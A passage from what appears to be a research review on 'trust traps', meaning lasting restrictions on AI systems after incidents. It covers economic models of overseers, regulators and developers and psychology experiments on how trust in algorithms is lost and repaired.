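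The overseer can also remove the trap by learning more from restricted work. If the restricted system adds 0.12 per period instead of 0.04, quality under restriction rises toward 0.6, which is above the bar of 0.5. Starting from 0.2, it passes the bar in the seventh period. Doubling the amount to 0.08 is not enough, because quality levels off at 0.4. The amount has to exceed 0.10, since 0.10 divided by the decay rate of 0.2 is 0.5. An overseer who doubled the testing budget and saw quality level off below the bar might wrongly conclude that testing doesn't work.

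| Version of the model | Where oversight quality ends up | Trap? |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.2 or 0.8, depending on the start | Yes |
| Restricted use adds 0.08 | 0.4 or 0.8, depending on the start | Yes |
| Restricted use adds 0.12 | 0.8 | No |
| Bar at 0.15 | 0.8 | No |
| Bar at 0.85 | 0.2 | No |
| Restricted use adds 0.16, wide use adds 0.04 | Alternates between about 0.47 and 0.53 | No |

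### The conditions for a trap

The model has a trap only if oversight quality decays. Without decay, even the original 0.04 per period would take the overseer from 0.2 to the bar in eight periods. Some decay is likely with AI systems, but old evidence can keep part of its value. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) estimates how much it keeps for self-driving vehicles. In its numerical example, 1,000 failure-free driving scenarios in one setting could replace about 120 in an easier one, where 9 percent of scenarios had adverse conditions instead of 14 percent. A restricted AI system usually does easier work than it would under wide use, so its record may transfer less well.

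A trust trap also requires that the restricted work teach the overseer little. How much it teaches depends partly on the records people keep. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) recommends recording how often an agent's outputs are right before correction, and basing its autonomy on that figure alone. Accuracy after correction reflects both the agent's competence and the reviewer's diligence. If a refund agent's drafts are right 95 percent of the time and clerks fix four-fifths of the errors, 99 percent of the final refunds are right. A retailer that stores only the final refunds could not distinguish this agent from one whose drafts are right 99 percent of the time and are never corrected.

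A small trial may teach an overseer almost as much as wide use would, or it may teach almost nothing. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) give the probability that a trial with m users produces useful information as (m/κ)^α. Here κ is the number of users that would guarantee useful information, and α, which is below 1, measures how quickly the probability falls as the trial gets smaller. If the trial has 1 percent of κ users, the probability is 63 percent when α is 0.1 but only 10 percent when α is 0.5. A trust trap is much more plausible at the higher value of α.

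When overseers can learn enough from small trials, they can relax restrictions in steps. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, propose starting a new type of system on a small scale and using its safe operation to justify expanding it, while keeping the risk of mishaps acceptable throughout. These steps work like the bridge investments in the poverty studies.

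The model also assumes that the overseer learns more from wide use than from restricted use, which is questionable. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, distinguishes what a firm learns in pilots from what it learns in production. Lessons from production may be of little use later if they depend on a brittle set-up, and a pilot designed around portable tests can be valuable even without production-scale use.

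Wide use of AI can also make people less skilled. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, modelled a population whose skills improve with practice and erode with reliance on AI. Either widespread or limited reliance could sustain itself, and a temporary fall in the price of AI could leave people dependent on it after the price rose again. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) finds a similar result for an individual, and that a more capable AI widens the range of starting points that lead to low skill.

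These are traps of too much reliance. If they describe overseers well, the two inputs in the second illustration should be swapped, so that restricted use adds 0.16 and wide use adds 0.04. Quality then rises during a restriction and falls after the overseer lifts it, so the system alternates between permission and restriction without getting stuck in either. But wide use may not affect every skill in the same way. Wide use of the refund agent could give the retailer better logs and alerts while its clerks forget how to judge a difficult claim. Whether this model can produce a trust trap depends on which effect is larger, which is an empirical question.

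The trap also requires the bar to lie between the two steady states. If the bar were 0.15, the restricted state would already meet it. If it were 0.85, even wide use could not keep quality high enough, and an overseer who started at 0.9 would have to restrict the system again after four periods. This second case can look like a trap from outside, because the restriction lasts and a one-off push does not lift it permanently. Whether the bar is too high is a separate question about safety, which cannot be answered with this model because it contains no measure of harm.

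Finally, the trap requires that too little evidence arrive from outside. In the second illustration, a steady supply worth 0.07 per period would be enough, since together with the 0.04 from restricted work it exceeds 0.10. This condition is probably hard to meet for a model that thousands of companies use, because each can learn from the others' experience if they share it. A company that built its own agent with unusual tools and data has fewer outside sources of evidence.

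Both illustrations also assume an overseer who compares current knowledge with a fixed bar and ignores the value of learning more. A more far-sighted overseer would sometimes use a system to learn about it. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) treats delegation to an AI as a bandit problem, a repeated choice between options with unknown payoffs. One standard method, Upper Confidence Bound, gives more weight to options the learner has tried less often. In preliminary simulations, a learner using this method converged on the best delegation policy. The paper describes such experimentation as promising for low-stakes or repeatable decisions, but favours a one-time calculation for high-impact ones. So a single competent overseer would be caught in a trap only if experimenting were not worthwhile, most obviously because it might cause severe harm.

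### Learning by deploying and learning by waiting

A restriction need not end all learning, because some information arrives with time. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that decides in each period how far to scale up a technology that may be good or bad for society. The firm can learn which it is by scaling up or by waiting, for instance when a side effect takes years to appear. Scaling up risks spreading a dangerous technology, because the model assumes the firm can never scale back, while waiting delays the benefits of a good one.

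The firm knows at least as much as the regulator. It may also care less about harms than society does, or gain more from success. Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the firm may scale up in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself, and adjusts it as information arrives from deployment or waiting. They prove that no other policy in their framework, including taxes, guarantees society a better worst-case result, whatever the firm knows and however its interests differ from society's in the ways they consider.

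The firm is always at least as eager to scale up as society is. If it stays below the cap, it has either learned something worrying or wants to keep the option of stopping in case bad news arrives, and society benefits from that caution too. If the firm scales up to the cap, society gets what the regulator would have chosen anyway.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also proved that, when the technology has a finite number of levels, this is the only such policy that the regulator would never later want to replace. This property could be useful after an incident, when a company may doubt an overseer's promise to restore permission. Under an adaptive speed limit, the company does not have to rely on a promise, because the regulator raises the cap when the evidence leads it to want to.

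Koh and Sanguanmoo's model leaves out cutbacks and forgetting, which both matter for a trust trap. The scale of the technology never falls, so an incident can at most halt its growth. Nobody forgets anything, so waiting can only add to the regulator's knowledge, whereas in the second illustration waiting did harm because oversight quality declined during the suspension. The model's conclusions therefore apply best where evidence lasts, and less well where a restricted system's overseers lose staff and practice.

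Even without forgetting, a cap can stay in place for ever. If waiting teaches the regulator nothing and further deployment looks too dangerous, nothing will change the regulator's mind, and keeping the cap can still be the best available policy. Koh and Sanguanmoo mention one way out, which is that a technology may become safer over time as people develop safeguards and institutions adapt. Waiting then has a second benefit. They assume that these improvements are harder to make once a technology operates at large scale.

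### When harm cannot be undone

The main objection to treating a lasting restriction as a problem is that lifting it could cause irreversible harm. The overseer in the second illustration could escape the trap without any investment if it allowed wide use when quality is 0.2. Quality would rise to 0.32, 0.42, 0.49 and 0.55, and permission would then sustain itself. But for four periods the system would be in wide use under oversight that the overseer considers inadequate. The retailer could perhaps accept that risk with a refund agent. An agent that controls a chemical process might cause an irreversible accident in the first period.

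Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, compares reversible and irreversible deployment over two periods. AI brings a benefit b for each unit of adoption. With probability μ it also causes damage d, which is larger than b. Harm is more likely to come to light the more widely people adopt the technology, and under full adoption it always does. (Some of the closed-form results in the January 2024 draft contain algebra slips, but the payoffs behind them are sound and give the figures below.)

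Suppose b is 1, d is 4, the probability of harm is 30 percent, and second-period payoffs count for 0.9 as much as first-period ones. Full deployment has an expected payoff of 1 − 0.3 × 4, or −0.2, in the first period. If deployment is reversible, society withdraws the technology if it proves harmful and otherwise keeps it. The second period then adds 0.9 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.63, for a total of 0.43, so the short-term loss is worth accepting for the information. If deployment is irreversible, society learns just as much but cannot act on it, and the total is −0.38.

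Gans also considers "lab learning", in which tests can reveal harm before any deployment. In the same example, waiting one period for a test gives the following results.

| Choice in the first period | Total payoff if deployment is reversible | Total payoff if deployment is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy fully | 0.43 | −0.38 |
| Never deploy | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a test that detects half of harmful systems | 0.23 | 0.23 |
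| Wait for a test that detects 80 percent of them | 0.47 | 0.47 |

If deployment is irreversible, waiting for even the weaker test is better than either deploying at once or giving up. If deployment is reversible, waiting is better only if the test detects more than about three-quarters of harmful systems.

A small first deployment can be worthwhile even when it is irreversible. If the probability of harm were 28 percent instead of 30, the best first step would be deployment at about 42 percent of full scale, though the expected gain would be only 0.03. Gans concludes more generally that a planner who is optimistic about AI should move more slowly when deployment is irreversible, while a pessimistic one may have reason to deploy a little to learn.

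Other economists reach different conclusions because they assume a different source of information. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023), society learns about risks over time, and it is best to adopt the technology gradually at first and faster later. As Gans reads their model, this learning happens whether or not anyone adopts the technology, which favours delay. Guerreiro and colleagues take a middle position, finding limited trials valuable when uncertainty is high and deployment is reversible. They recommend that a regulator first choose between release and a trial, then use the trial's results to decide whether to release the system or withdraw it.

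So for a restriction imposed after an incident, the quality of tests outside normal use matters as much as how irreversible the harm is. Gans expects learning from lab tests to work where a system behaves in the world as it did in the test. Such learning can miss effects that arise only when people change their behaviour in response to AI, as when customers learn to exploit the refund agent.

A restriction can therefore be both a trust trap and the right decision, because the overseer has to decide from what it knows, which may not match how safe the system really is. In the first illustration, about one in seven stopped systems was safe, and the full stop trapped each of these. If a failure would do little harm, the overseer should let some tasks through to find the safe systems. If a single failure could kill people, it may be right to keep all the systems stopped, even though about one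 in seven could safely do more.

An overseer can roughly estimate the harm done while gathering the missing evidence. The stopped system with a 1 percent failure rate needed 60 permitted tasks on average to recover, during which it would fail 0.6 times. If each failure is a wrong refund of $50, the expected loss is only $30. A stricter limit on harm requires far more evidence. To be 95 percent confident that a system fails on fewer than one task in 10,000, starting with no other information, an overseer needs about 30,000 tasks without a failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites earlier work identifying circumstances in which road testing cannot feasibly show that self-driving vehicles are as reliable as people want. In such cases, overseers need evidence that exposes nobody to the hazard, such as simulations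 or tests on isolated equipment. If that evidence is also unconvincing, the restriction should stay.

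## Models of developers, regulators and users reacting to one another

A single overseer may keep a safe system restricted for lack of evidence. When developers and regulators react to one another, a restriction can sustain itself even if nobody is mistaken. A developer that expects to stay restricted whatever it does may stop paying for safety work. Its systems are then unsafe, and the regulator is right to restrict them. Both would be better off if the developer did the safety work and the regulator rewarded it, but neither gains by changing course alone.

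### Distrust and demand for regulation

*Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) uses a three-stage model to explain why people in countries with corrupt governments often ask for more regulation.

1. People become either civic or uncivic, according to what their families teach them, and anyone may later start a business. An uncivic entrepreneur harms everyone else, for example by polluting, and the harm is greater than anything the business can earn. A civic entrepreneur does no harm.
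2. Citizens vote on whether to regulate entry into business. Nobody can tell who is civic, so the rule has to apply to everyone.
3. Officials, who come from the same population, enforce the rule. Civic officials refuse all applicants. Uncivic officials admit anyone who pays a bribe, which only uncivic entrepreneurs are willing to do.

Let α be the civic share of the population and e the harm done by each uncivic entrepreneur. A business produces 1/2 on average, so society's net output without regulation is about 1/2 − (1 − α)e. With regulation it is (1 − α)² × (3/4 − e)/2, because the only people who run businesses are uncivic entrepreneurs who meet an uncivic official and produce enough to afford the bribe. If e is 2, society does better without regulation only when more than about 73 percent of people are civic.

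Below that level, citizens vote for regulation, and civic people do worse than uncivic ones, since they get neither a business nor bribes. Above it, there is no regulation, and civic people do slightly better because Aghion and colleagues assume they are a little more productive. The population therefore ends up either entirely civic and unregulated or entirely uncivic and regulated. Citizens in the uncivic state are right to want even corrupt regulation, because when e is 2, their net output is −0.625 with it and −1.5 without it. A complete ban on business would raise it to zero, so they would prefer even more control.

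Bribery has no obvious counterpart in AI oversight. But Aghion and colleagues note that a simpler version of their model, with no officials and regulation that just prohibits production, would also have two stable states. That version is closer to a blanket restriction on AI systems, under which a careful developer earns no more than a careless one.

The data fit the model fairly well. Across 57 countries, the share of people who say one can't be too careful in dealing with others accounts for about a third of the variation in how many steps it takes to open a business. The relationship holds after adjusting for income, education and population, but not among poor countries alone. In post-communist countries, people who distrusted others were 4 percentage points more likely to prefer a planned economy.

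Correlations like these cannot show whether regulation causes distrust. Aghion and colleagues had no outside factor that changed regulation without also affecting trust. They could not use a country's legal tradition, for example, because the colonisers who introduced it also brought their beliefs. They instead studied the end of communism, treating it as a sudden loosening of state control in low-trust societies. The model implies that such a loosening increases corruption and the demand for control, and reduces trust.

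In a 2006 survey, 81 percent of households in these countries said corruption had risen since 1989. Between 1990 and 2000, the share of people who thought taking a bribe could be justified rose by 7.7 percentage points more than in rich OECD countries. Distrust of civil servants rose by 12.5 points more, but distrust of people in general rose by only 2.5 points more, a difference that could be due to chance. These shifts may be due to deregulation, but the end of communism changed so much at once that nobody can say so with confidence.

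If the model is right, simply lifting a restriction is a poor way out of this kind of trap. Loosening controls makes things worse in a society below the threshold, because the people or firms it frees still have no reason to behave well.

### When a high bar confirms itself

*Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) models a similar loop in hiring. Employers cannot see whether a worker has acquired a skill, so they rely on an imperfect test. If they expect few members of a group to be skilled, they demand a higher score from that group. Acquiring the skill then brings less reward, so fewer members acquire it, which confirms the employers' low expectation. Two groups that start out identical can therefore end up with different levels of skill.

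In this model, the benefit of acquiring the skill equals the value of the better job times how much the skill raises the chance of passing. The benefit is zero if the bar is so high that nobody passes or so low that everybody does.

An invented example applies this to AI. A regulator has restricted a developer's systems after an incident. Regaining permission would be worth 10 to the developer, and the necessary safety work costs 4. The regulator can keep the restriction or offer an audit and restore permission if the system passes. Safe systems pass 90 percent of the time and unsafe ones 20 percent. A safe system in use benefits the public by 5, an unsafe one harms it by 10, and an audit costs the public 1. Each cell gives the developer's expected payoff, followed by the public's.

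| | Regulator keeps the restriction | Regulator offers an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pays for safety work | −4, 0 | 5, 3.5 |
| Developer does not | 0, 0 | 2, −3 |

If the developer expects an audit, doing the work raises its payoff from 2 to 5. If it expects the restriction to stay, the work only lowers its payoff. A regulator that cares about the public will audit a developer that has done the work and keep the restriction on one that hasn't. So in both the top-right and the bottom-left outcomes, neither side gains by changing its choice alone. The regulator will offer an audit only if it believes the chance that the developer has done the work is above 46 percent, and the developer will do the work only if it believes the chance of an audit is above 57 percent.

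Testing the restricted system would not reveal this trap, because an evaluator would correctly find the system unsafe. It is more useful to ask why the developer never did the safety work, and whether it would have done so if it had expected an audit.

The audit also has to be accurate, because the developer gains from safety work only if it raises the chance of passing by more than 40 percentage points. If unsafe systems passed 60 percent of the time, the developer would earn 6 without the work and 5 with it, so only the restricted outcome would remain.

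With a single regulator, the trap looks fairly easy to escape. The regulator could announce the audit in advance, and the developer could believe the announcement, because the regulator prefers to audit once the safety work is done. Coate and Loury make a similar point about a single employer, who could experiment with different standards. In their model, the trap lasts because there are many employers and no single one has much effect on what workers expect. Suppose the regulator is replaced by 100 equally valuable customers, who each decide whether to offer the developer an audit. The safety work pays only if at least 58 of them do, so a customer that offered one alone would be paying to audit an unsafe system.

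Forcing evaluators to approve more may not help either. Coate and Loury studied a rule requiring employers to promote both groups at the same rate. The rule ended the stereotype in some cases, but in others, employers who remained pessimistic complied by lowering their standard for the group they distrusted, which gave that group less reason to acquire the skill. Coate and Loury thought rewarding workers directly for advancing would be more reliable.

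The example has another weakness. A regulator certain that the developer had done the work would rather skip the audit, because the public would then gain 5 instead of 3.5. But a developer that expected approval without an audit would earn 10 by skipping the work and only 6 by doing it.

### What happens when users stop checking

Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, built a model around this problem, with users in place of the regulator. They define trust as a decision to check less often. Users and developers meet repeatedly, and each side tends to copy whatever strategies are earning more. Developers either pay for safety or don't. Users have five strategies:

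- adopt every time, without checking
- never adopt
- adopt once, then check every round and adopt only if the developer was safe in the previous one
- begin as a checker, but after several safe rounds adopt freely and check only occasionally
- begin as a checker, but after several unsafe rounds stop adopting and check only occasionally for improvement

In the main simulations, each encounter lasts ten rounds. In each round, a user gains 4 from using a safe system and loses 0.8 from using an unsafe one. The developer gains 4 if its system is adopted and loses 0.5 by making it safe. If the penalty for unsafe systems is 0.1, a developer whose users never check gets 3.9 per round by being unsafe and 3.5 by being safe. If its users check, an unsafe developer is adopted only once in ten rounds, so its average falls to 0.39. Developers therefore do better by being safe if at least a little over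 a tenth of users check and the rest adopt without checking.

Bashir and colleagues found three simple outcomes that can persist.

| Long-run outcome | When it is stable |
|---|---|
| Nobody adopts, and developers are unsafe | Unsafe systems leave users worse off than not adopting |
| Everyone adopts, and developers are unsafe | Unsafe systems still benefit users on balance, and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety |
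| Everyone adopts, and developers are safe | The penalty is larger than the cost of safety |

If unsafe systems harm users and the penalty exceeds the cost of safety, universal adoption of safe systems and universal refusal are both stable, which is the pattern a trap requires. Suppose the penalty is 1 and users either always adopt or never do. Users then benefit from adopting if more than a sixth of developers are safe, and developers benefit from being safe if more than half of users adopt. If 40 percent of users adopt and 10 percent of developers are safe, both shares fall to zero. With a larger penalty, developers would benefit from safety at a lower level of adoption, but universal refusal would remain stable because the penalty applies only to systems that people use.

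The cost of checking affects which outcome the parties reach. With the penalty at 0.1 and a low checking cost, wary users kept developers safe in the simulation. With a checking cost of 0.5, the population cycled, with users relaxing once developers were safe, developers then cutting corners, and wary users multiplying again. At a cost of 1, too few users checked, developers became unsafe, and users stopped adopting. With so small a penalty, even the good result at a low checking cost is not stable in the long run, because users who skip the checks do slightly better while developers are safe. Bashir and colleagues therefore recommend both low checking costs and substantial sanctions.

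They also simulated users and developers who learn by trial and error, and found that more experimentation helped. With a checking cost of 2, half the value of a safe system, safe development disappeared when the learners tried a random strategy 1 percent of the time, but 56 percent of developers remained safe when they did so 10 percent of the time. Occasional exploration kept a bad state from becoming permanent, as it does with the hot stove effect.

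Checking developers takes less effort if one party does it for many users. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) models journalists who investigate developers and tell users what they learn. The benefit depends on the journalists actually investigating, since in this model journalists who don't investigate give random recommendations.

Bashir and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats users as interchangeable, treats developers the same way, represents regulators only by a fixed penalty, and ignores that people see only some incidents. That last omission is serious for a trust trap, because restrictions often follow the incidents that become public. The model also doesn't include anyone restricting a system after a failure. It shows how users can permanently avoid a technology, which is related to a lasting restriction but different from it.

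### One developer's incident, everyone's restriction

Outsiders often cannot tell careful firms from careless ones, so one firm's accident can damage all of them. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, measured this among 735 American chemical firms from 1980 to 2000, using the effect of 92 accidents on the share prices of firms other than the one responsible. Before the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people, the average accident cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3 percent of their value. In the five years after Bhopal, it cost them about 1.1 percent.

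Whether a shared reputation makes firms more careful depends on how much of the damage each firm bears itself. Suppose ten AI developers each have a 10 percent chance of causing a serious incident in a given year. A developer can eliminate its own risk for $3 million, which also saves it $1 million in expected liability, for a net cost of $2 million. If each incident costs every developer $5 million in lost business, a developer's precautions save it an expected $0.5 million more and save the other nine $4.5 million between them. No developer pays for precautions, although all ten would be better off if they all did. If each incident cost every developer $25 million, each would take precautions because it would save itself $2.5 million, more than the net cost.

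Baniak and Grajzl (2012), in *Equilibrium and Welfare in a Model of Torts with Industry Reputation Effects*, proved a general version of this result. When the shared damage is small, no firm takes precautions, and when it is large, they all do. In between, some firms may take precautions while others don't, because they assume that each further accident hurts the industry more than the last, which gives a firm more reason to be careful when its rivals are careless. This works against a trap, which requires carelessness by some firms to make others more careless.

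A blanket restriction can reverse that effect, because once one incident has triggered it, further incidents add little. Suppose any incident leads to a restriction that costs each of the ten developers $40 million. If the other nine are careful, a developer's precautions reduce its expected loss by $4 million, which is more than their net cost of $2 million. If the other nine are careless, there is a 61 percent chance that at least one of them triggers the restriction anyway, so precautions save only about $1.5 million, less than they cost. The industry can therefore remain in a state where every developer is careful or one where every developer is careless. Precautions are worth their cost to a developer only if six or fewer of its rivals are careless.

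In the careless state, the industry has a 65 percent chance of being restricted in any year, and the restriction looks deserved. If the restriction applied only to the developer responsible for the incident, precautions would save each developer $4 million whatever the others did, and only the careful state would remain.

When an accident at one firm hurts the others, firms also have a reason to police one another, as American nuclear operators set out to do after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The chemical industry responded to Bhopal with a programme called Responsible Care. Barnett and King found that after it began, an accident at one firm did negligible harm to other firms on average, because accidents at member firms no longer hurt the rest of the industry as much.

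However, earlier studies had found that members reduced their pollution no faster than other firms. The programme had no outside certification, and its first element was mostly plant tours, advertising and contact with local officials. Barnett and King suggest that it worked by giving the public reassuring information. If so, an industry can reduce suspicion of all its firms without becoming safer, and a regulator should not treat calmer investors or neighbours as evidence that a restriction is no longer needed.

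Companies seem to need outside pressure to police one another. According to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, effective self-regulation programmes rely on the threat of regulation or on pressure from campaigners, and they assess compliance impartially, often through third parties. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) expects that an AI accident on the scale of Three Mile Island would damage all frontier developers, and sees preventing one as a collective action problem. He proposes a specialised insurer, ideally owned by the developers it covers, which would have its own reasons to monitor them. Trout works for an AI insurance company. The size of these effects in AI is unknown, and *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the effect of publicised failures on developers' incentives as an open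 question.

### Conditions for a trap between several parties

Unlike the model of a single overseer whose skills fade, none of these models needs oversight quality to decay. They need other conditions.

The most basic condition for a trust trap is that developers are not rewarded for safety work while the restriction lasts. This is plausible where the developer does not pay for accidents itself. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), for example, assumes that the company providing a model bears neither liability nor direct reputational damage when firms that build on it have accidents. The condition fails if customers outside the restricted market pay more for safe systems, or if the developer needs the same safety work for another product. A researcher could test for it by checking whether developers that invested more in safety after an incident regained permission any sooner.

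The trap also requires verification to be costly or inaccurate, but not too much so. In the payoff table, an audit costing more than 4.5 would not be worthwhile even for a developer known to have done the work, so the restriction would be the only stable outcome and a one-off push could not end it for good. If the audit were free, the regulator would offer it whenever it thought the developer was more than 31 percent likely to have done the work, down from 46 percent. A free audit that no unsafe system could pass would end the trap, because the regulator would lose nothing by offering it to everyone.

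A trap can arise without a penalty on the whole group, since the payoff table contains a trap even with a single developer. A group penalty makes a trap harder to escape, because a careful developer can no longer protect itself by its own efforts. It can only try to persuade its rivals to be careful, or persuade the regulator to treat careful and careless developers differently.

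## Experiments on how trust is lost and regained

The models of a single overseer assume that people who see a system fail use it less, and then learn less about it. Psychologists have tested the drop in use many times but rarely the drop in learning, because most of their participants could keep watching the system after they stopped relying on it. People who can still see what a distrusted system does, and whether it was right, can correct a judgement that was too harsh and so avoid the hot stove effect.

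The experiments are also narrower than a company's decision to restrict an AI system. Most participants were students or online workers with little money at stake, and their mistakes harmed nobody else.

### Watching an algorithm make mistakes

The best-known result comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five experiments with 2,367 people. In the first, 361 people and a statistical model used the same application data to predict how past business students had ranked in their class. The researchers randomly assigned people to see 15 of the model's predictions alongside the true results, to make 15 predictions of their own and see the results, to do both, or to skip this stage. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's predictions or their own for ten more students.

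The model's predictions were worth $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for people's own. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not, and they had less confidence in it, averaging about 2.5 on a five-point scale compared with about 3.1. Seeing their own errors did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves.

Across the five experiments, 83 percent of those who saw both sets of predictions saw the model outperform the human, yet this group was still among the least likely to choose the model. The pattern also appeared when people chose between the model and another participant, so pride in their own judgement cannot fully explain it.

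These experiments show that trust falls, but they could not show whether it would have returned, because participants made one choice and could not revise it. Participants saw the model's predictions while making their final predictions, but did not learn which were right.

Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues (2024) write in *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* that few later experiments have followed people's reactions over time in the same way. They cite two in which people cut their use of an algorithm's advice more sharply than their use of human advice after errors, and six in which people came to rely on an algorithm more as they saw it make accurate predictions. Both effects appeared in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), where trust rose over time as people saw the system do well, but dropped immediately after its advice turned out worse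 than their own judgement.

### Letting people correct the output

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey later found that letting people adjust a model's predictions partly overcomes their reluctance to use it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), 288 people predicted school students' test results and could use a model that they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32 percent chose the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged, but 76 percent did when they could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles. The size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered. In another experiment, 71 percent chose the model when they could adjust its predictions by up to 10 percentiles, 68 percent when they could adjust them by up to 2, and 47 percent when they could not adjust them.

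All these people chose before they had used the model, so a further experiment with 818 people tested what happened afterwards. In a first round of ten predictions, some had to use the model's output unchanged and others could adjust it. Everyone then learned how far off their predictions had been. Only those who could not adjust the output became significantly less satisfied with their method. When choosing a method for a second round, 12 percent of this group were willing to rely entirely on the model, compared with 30 percent of those who had been able to adjust its output. The most popular choice in every group was to use the model and adjust its output.

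Letting people correct a system's outputs is a mild restriction, like letting a clerk change the refund agent's drafts, and people keep getting evidence about the system as long as they use it.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) replicated the main effect with 280 people who predicted demand for rental bikes. When people could adjust the model's predictions, 73.9 percent chose the model, compared with 51.1 percent when they could not. Showing people how the model weighed each factor made no significant difference (63.9 percent compared with 60.2), though the study was too small to rule out a modest effect. These participants also chose before they had seen any particular error, so the replication supports the value of control but provides little evidence about recovery after a failure.

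People's willingness to use a system is also a poor guide to how well they oversee it. In *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it*, Tse, Hanaki and Mao showed participants an algorithm's forecast of a share price, then let them submit any number. Without a practice stage, participants did not rely significantly more on a good algorithm than on a poor one.

### People who trust too much

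Other studies have found no aversion to algorithms. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported that people preferred algorithmic to human judgement. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) describes a preregistered experiment in which people evaluated answers to economic questions and did not systematically favour answers from humans.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) presents striking evidence of excessive trust. In the first experiment, 123 students answered hard questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on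 the group. After each conversation, the students learned the correct answer.

With this feedback, the students became warier. When the always-wrong adviser disagreed with them, it persuaded them 56 percent of the time in the first conversation but only 35 percent in the fourth. On the fifth question, however, which was chosen because they had been unsure of their answer, it persuaded 61 percent of them, even though it had been wrong in all four earlier conversations. Without feedback, the students and other participants in the later experiments did not learn to tell the advisers apart. A consistently wrong adviser persuaded them 48 percent of the time, and a consistently right one 38 percent.

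A trust trap requires overseers to become too cautious and stay that way. Jones and colleagues found that people mostly trusted too much, even when they had good reason for caution. The test was a hard one, since the model was trying to persuade the students and people often get the questions wrong. Still, if a company's reviewers behave like these students, a restriction after an incident may correct excessive trust that they would not have corrected themselves.

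### Apologies, explanations and better performance

Experiments on trust repair start with a failure and test what brings trust back. In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (2024), Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves asked 300 people to judge a simulated AI's labels for pictures of shapes or animals. Some pictures showed familiar things, such as a cat, and others showed obscure or invented ones, so participants could not tell whether those labels were right. The AI was accurate at first, then inaccurate, then accurate again. Before the last phase, it apologised, denied responsibility, promised to do better, announced that its model had been updated, or did nothing.

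Renewed accuracy alone restored only part of the lost trust. An apology worked better than a promise, a promise worked better than no message, and a denial worked worst. Announcing a model update raised trust above its original level. The AI was equally accurate in every group, so the extra trust came from the announcement, not better performance. An overseer who lifted a restriction because of that announcement would be relying on an untested claim.

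In *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations*, Martell, Baweja and Dreslin (2025) showed 68 people a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions, with an error in the third, and tracked their trust answer by answer. Trust dropped immediately after the error, then recovered roughly logarithmically, quickly at first and more slowly later. It recovered at the same rate whether people saw confidence scores, read an explanation of the system's capabilities, or could give feedback and exercise some control. Some participants said they still distrusted the model at the end, even though its later answers were accurate.

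Trust can recover slowly like this without any bias. After the error, the model had been right on two of three questions, or 67 percent. Its record then rose to 75 percent, 80 percent and eventually 95 percent, in smaller and smaller steps. Someone whose trust followed the model's overall record would also have recovered quickly at first and slowly later. It would also have been reasonable to finish with less trust than before the error, because a system that is right 95 percent of the time deserves less trust than one that has never been wrong.

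Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, found that people initially favoured algorithmic financial advisers over human ones, but that one piece of bad advice substantially reduced their trust.

Research on robots is similarly mixed. Combining an explanation with an apology is among the most effective responses to a mistake, according to a review of earlier work in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), and people trust a robot more if it tries to fix its mistake, even imperfectly, than if it does nothing. But *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites evidence that apologies, explanations and promises all become less effective as failures accumulate, and that a broken promise damages trust more than a simpler response would have.

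*When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment in which no such response restored trust to its original level. However, the robot kept failing, so participants may not have had time to regain trust between failures. The paper also describes an experiment in which the explanation that repaired trust best blamed external factors. This is worrying for anyone who uses restored trust as a sign of restored safety, because a developer has an incentive to give that explanation whether or not it is true.

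Apologies also seem to repair feelings better than judgements of ability. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), people's view of how a robot communicated recovered strongly after it apologised, but their view of its competence recovered only partly. Participants aged 18 to 24 soon lost the trust they had regained, while those aged 25 to 30 kept it. The study recommends that robots automatically start asking for human confirmation after repeated errors, a restriction that would let them keep working under human supervision.

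### What people can see after they stop relying on a system

Neuroscience News' *Learning Bias, Not Distrust* reports on a study that attributes some apparent algorithm aversion to missing feedback about rejected advice rather than to a dislike of machines. An experiment can detect this kind of trap only if participants who stop relying on the system also stop seeing its results, and the main experiments differ in whether they do.

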